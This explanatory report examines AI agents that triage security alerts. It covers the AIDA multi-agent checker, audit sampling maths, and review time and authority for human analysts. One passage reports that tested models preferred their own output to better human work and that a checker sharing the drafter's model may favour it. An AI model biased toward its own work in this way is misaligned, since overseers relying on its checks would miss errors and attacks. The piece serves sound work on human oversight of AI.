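A second AI can check a recommendation before a person sees it, or decide whether a person needs to see it. Tsegai and colleagues tested several versions of this setup on 1,247 recorded alerts, 225 of them from attacks. They first ran a GPT-4.1 agent in five common ways, and it missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts in all five.

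Two of the five had the agent review its own decision, which made the results worse. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The agent mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

The researchers then built AIDA, which uses three AI agents. The first investigates an alert and proposes a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and the third decides. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

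The separate checking does not seem to explain the drop in missed attacks. The deciding agent reversed 31 proposed verdicts, and all 31 were false alarms. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent caught 50 by itself, as many as the full system. AIDA's way of investigating probably explains the drop. It treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. On average, it made 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

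AIDA's results may also overstate its ability. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA did, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance, but real attacks are seldom so easy to separate from harmless activity. On a second set of recordings, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks. It missed the other because its search had found only the original alert and all three agents accepted that incomplete evidence, which shows that agents reading the same evidence can make the same mistake.

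Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models it tested preferred their own output to better human work. A checker built on the same model as the drafter could similarly favor the drafter's work, so a different model is safer.

*Flow-by-Flow* correctly objects that someone still has to verify an AI that checks another AI. People can do this by auditing a sample of the two AIs' joint decisions, without repeating every check.

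Disagreement between AI systems can also help decide which cases a person should review. The best of the five basic approaches caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts, but the five together caught 199. If analysts had read every alert that any approach flagged, they would have read 342, including 143 false alarms. They would have skipped more than 900 others and missed 26 attack alerts, compared with 91 for the best approach alone.

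### Comparing the hours and missed attacks

In an invented example, a SOC has 1,000 alerts, 20 of them real attacks, and each review takes five minutes. The AI closes 90% of the 980 harmless alerts, leaving 98. One version of the AI also closes 40% of the attacks, which is about the lowest miss rate among the basic approaches. Another closes 3%, as AIDA does. The example assumes for now that analysts recognise every attack they read.

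| What people review | Alerts | Hours | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 83.3 | 0 |
| What the AI escalates, if it misses 3% | 117 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| What the AI escalates, if it misses 40% | 110 | 9.2 | 8 |
| The same, plus a random 5% of what it closes | 155 | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| The same, plus the riskiest 10% of what it closes | 199 | 16.6 | 4 |

The last row assumes that half of the wrongly closed attacks are among the riskiest tenth of closed alerts.

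Both versions of the AI save about 74 hours. The one that misses 40% of attacks saves slightly more, because analysts have fewer attacks to read. A manager who tracked only hours would have no reason to prefer the better one.

How often the AI misses attacks does affect whether people should read the alerts it closes, which Microsoft's resolve-benign rule leaves unread. If the AI misses 40% of attacks, reading all the alerts it closes takes another 74 hours and finds eight attacks, or about nine hours per attack. If it misses 3%, the same reading takes more than 120 hours per attack found. For a SOC that loses 100 hours to each missed attack, reading them all is worthwhile with the AI that misses 40% but not with the one that misses 3%.

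Real analysts also miss attacks. If they recognise only 80% of the attacks they read, they miss four when they review everything. When they rely on the better AI, they miss about 4.5, only slightly more, and do an eighth of the work. With the poorer AI, they miss more than ten.

### What a random audit can find

The 5% audit in the table takes 3.7 hours and, on average, catches fewer than one of the eight attacks. About two-thirds of the time, it catches none. An audit is a poor way to stop attacks, but it can measure how many the AI misses.

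Suppose the SOC repeats the audit over 20 batches of 1,000 alerts. With the poorer AI, analysts read 890 closed alerts and find about eight attacks. They read one closure in twenty, so they estimate that the AI wrongly closed 160 attacks. It correctly escalated 240, so its estimated miss rate is 160 out of 400, or 40%. Because this estimate rests on only about eight attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 57%. The audit would recover only about eight of the estimated 160 missed attacks.

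With the better AI, the same audit would usually find one missed attack or none. If it found none, the SOC could be 95% confident that the AI had missed fewer than about 60 attacks in the 20,000 alerts, or up to roughly 13% of all attacks. The audit can distinguish a very bad AI from a fairly good one, but confirming a miss rate as low as 3% would take far more audits that find no missed attacks.

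Auditors should read the sampled alerts without seeing the AI's verdict, because in the phishing trial, people who worked without AI caught more of the attacks it had wrongly cleared than people who saw its verdicts.

A team can find more attacks by auditing riskier alerts more often. In the example, if the team moved all 45 audits to the riskiest tenth of closures, it would find about two attacks per batch instead of 0.4. But it would learn nothing about the other 90%, where a new kind of attack might go unnoticed. It makes sense to spend most of the audit time on risky alerts and keep some for a random sample of the rest.

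### Giving reviewers enough time and authority

A review policy also has to fit the time reviewers have. If an analyst has six hours a day for reviews and each takes five minutes, the limit should be 72 alerts. If 120 arrive, the analyst can review 72 properly or spend three minutes on each of the 120. It is usually better to leave the 48 least risky alerts unread and record that nobody checked them. If the analyst skims all 120, the records will show 120 reviews, and the manager won't see that there is too little time to review them properly.

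Patent offices provide evidence that shorter reviews are worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of examiners who got less time for each application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Nobody has established how many alerts an analyst should review, so a SOC should time some thorough reviews and use those times to calculate a limit.

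The limit should allow for the extra time an analyst needs to correct a case after disagreeing with the recommendation. An analyst held to a target of 12 alerts an hour would be penalized for finding a mistake. Managers can avoid this by leaving overturned recommendations out of speed targets or giving them a separate time allowance.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on their doubts. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations using those systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Passi and Singh recommend deciding in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, order it to repeat the work or challenge its output. If an analyst needs a manager's permission for every override, the manager holds the authority and has to be available.

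This matters most at night, when a junior analyst may be the only person on shift. The analyst might be allowed to disconnect a lecturer's laptop but not the university's payroll server, even if the AI has wrongly classified the server's traffic as harmless. The rota should therefore name a senior colleague who will answer the phone and can order the disconnection. If the alarm turns out to be false, the manager should judge the analyst's decision by the evidence available that night.
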